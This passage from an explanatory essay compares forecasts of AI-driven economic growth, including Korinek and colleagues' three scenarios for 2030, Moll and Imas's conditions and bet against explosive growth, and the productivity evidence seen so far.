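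Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 instead. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do whatever people do, and that robots with general human abilities will arrive around the end of this decade. It also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI systems that carry what they learn from one task to another. This is a fair criticism of extending the old rate of automation. But the 30% forecast depends almost entirely on when such robots arrive, and rapid progress in mental tasks is only indirect evidence about when they will be able to rewire an old house or look after a patient with dementia.

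### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues ask what would follow if AI spread at different speeds between 2026 and 2030, rather than extrapolating from past growth. They assign no probabilities to their three scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the study in September 2026.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
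| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers instead of assisting them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

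Most of the result follows from multiplying a few of the assumptions. In the extreme scenario, AI does 50% × 60%, or 30%, of all work. Measured in logarithms, the productivity gain on that work is 0.80. Labour earns 60% of income before AI, so TFP rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 14%. (The full model gives 13%.)

GDP rises much more than TFP because firms build more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of output. Firms would therefore have to invest roughly two years' worth of American output, on top of normal investment, in about three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues let capital grow faster than historical saving rates would allow, because computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and companies can raise money for it around the world.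 Even so, this extra investment looks like the hardest part of the scenario to achieve.

AI's effect on research contributes surprisingly little. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues leave out any feedback from research to AI itself, and instead include AI's improvement in their assumptions about how much it can do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion, says self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. The scenario therefore assumes rapid AI progress and works out its consequences, without showing that such progress will happen.

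The study also doesn't cover growth after 2030, partly because it leaves out robots. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work by then. Mental work makes up 62% of the total, so AI's share could only about double again. Once AI had finished spreading, growth would fall back from its 2030 rate of 15.4% unless AI moved into physical work or kept getting better at mental work.

### Five conditions and a bet

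The economists Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding but doubt that economic growth will too. They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They say that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Even growth of 4.7% a year would be remarkable, since it would make Americans twice as rich in fifteen years.

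They have no theoretical objection to much faster growth. A standard textbook model produces an explosion if machines can replace workers, since adding more machines then no longer runs into a shortage of people to operate them. But they argue that double-digit growth needs all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to personal services, scarce physical goods and other things that still need people.
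- Customers buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

A list like this can make faster growth look less likely than it is, because the conditions aren't independent. AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably also automate a lot of research. If the five conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 72% for there to be a 20% chance that all of them hold.

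The last condition may not be necessary, either. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15% even though AI adds almost nothing through research outside AI. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe how growth could reach 30% without new ideas, using only cheap AI workers. Moll and Imas's conditions on spending and investment are better supported, since the spending condition reflects Baumol's mechanism and the extreme scenario needs an extraordinary amount of new capital.

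Moll has also bet on his view, on terms given in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). His side wins unless American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. (Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions.) The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on such growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

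Each side presumably thinks the odds favour it, so that 20% is not an agreed forecast. The threshold is also so high that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would only just pass it, and Moll would still win if growth reached 12%, far above his own baseline. The bet therefore tests whether growth explodes soon, but not whether AI causes a growth jump as large as earlier ones.

### Why economists and AI insiders disagree

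Many people in the AI industry expect growth far above Moll and Imas's baseline. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. They also quote the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

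*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) collects such predictions in a table. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 18% from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in a scenario in which AGI also cuts wages by about 85%. Cunningham separates "AI insiders" from economists and institutions, but not all the economists' predictions are low, since Korinek's work appears near the top of the range.

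The gap is much smaller outside the best-known forecasts. A survey published in March 2026 asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public about AI's economic effects. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of just 2.5% a year. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed the median answers about AI's abilities and use into their model. The result was close to their "substantial" scenario, with GDP about 8% higher by 2030. People who expect powerful AI don't necessarily expect explosive growth, and their answers about AI can imply more growth than they would predict if asked directly.

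Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to bottlenecks, which economists take more seriously than AI optimists do. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that factories and resources could support rapid growth once machines replaced labour, so anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. That prediction may be correct, but it is about technology, in which economists have no special expertise.

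This argument is right about full automation but doesn't cover partial automation. If machines do 80% or 90% of the work, growth depends on elasticities, spending and investment, which economists do study. Jones and Tonetti's model includes full automation, but reaching it still takes decades because the tasks that remain are the hardest for machines.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the disagreement comes from people's starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. The essay, written by a sceptic, says that years of argument have changed few minds on either side. Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders may generalise from their own industry, want the forecasts to be true, or find the mathematics of growth seductive. Economists can make a similar mistake by generalising from a century of steady growth.

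Charles Jones is between the two sides. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he thinks the change will take about thirty years instead of five.

### The evidence so far

American productivity figures show no clear jump in growth. The 2025 figures that Frey cites look even weaker once adjusted for how hard people and machines were working. Busy firms get more out of the same workers and equipment, which can look like technological progress, so unadjusted figures for a single year are an unreliable guide to AI's effects.

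But little effect should be visible yet. Korinek and colleagues' starting assumptions imply that AI had raised TFP by a total of 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026. That is roughly 0.1 percentage points a year over about three years, too little to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Almost all of the difference between their three scenarios appears after 2027, so the lack of a boom so far is only weak evidence against the extreme scenario.

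Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada found that the American "AI economy" was growing 2,000% a year, according to the newsletter Import AI, and asked why this growth is so hard to see in GDP. Part of the reason could be that the sector is small. If it makes up 0.01% of spending, growth of 2,000% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

Estimates of how much AI helps people at work give more detail about bottlenecks. Conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, suggest that people become about five times as productive at the tasks they bring to it. Korinek and colleagues assume a gain of only 35–57% for mid-2026, based on field trials and evidence from leading firms, including work by Demirer and co-authors.

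Bottlenecks could explain much of this gap. If AI makes a worker five times as fast at a third of the job, and the rest takes as long as before, the worker gets only 36% more done. The calculation is only an illustration, since the two estimates come from different kinds of evidence and firms may need time to reorganise. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that speeding up one task raises total output by the same proportion.

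AI's achievements in research are much more dramatic. Jones and Tonetti cite AlphaFold, an AI system that solved the protein-folding problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Moll and Imas, despite their doubts about growth, cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a sign that the explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. In programming, Charles Jones reports in his slides that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any person on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam.

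Such results make it hard to argue that AI can't do original mental work, but they come from problems whose answers are fairly easy to check. A computer can check a proof much more easily than it can check whether a research report addresses the right question.

Mathematics is also unusually free of the bottlenecks that matter for growth. A mathematician needs no laboratory, factory or customers, whereas a new drug needs clinical trials and a new battery needs a production line. Success in mathematics can therefore show that AI relieves a shortage of mental work in some kinds of research, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly firms can turn research into goods.

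Productivity data should become more informative fairly soon. If AI spreads as Korinek and colleagues assume, it will do about 7% of American work by the start of 2028 in the extreme scenario and about 2% in the modest one. In the extreme scenario, AI would have added around 1.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, roughly as much as the improvement during the computer boom of 1997–2005. An effect that large should be visible even in noisy figures.
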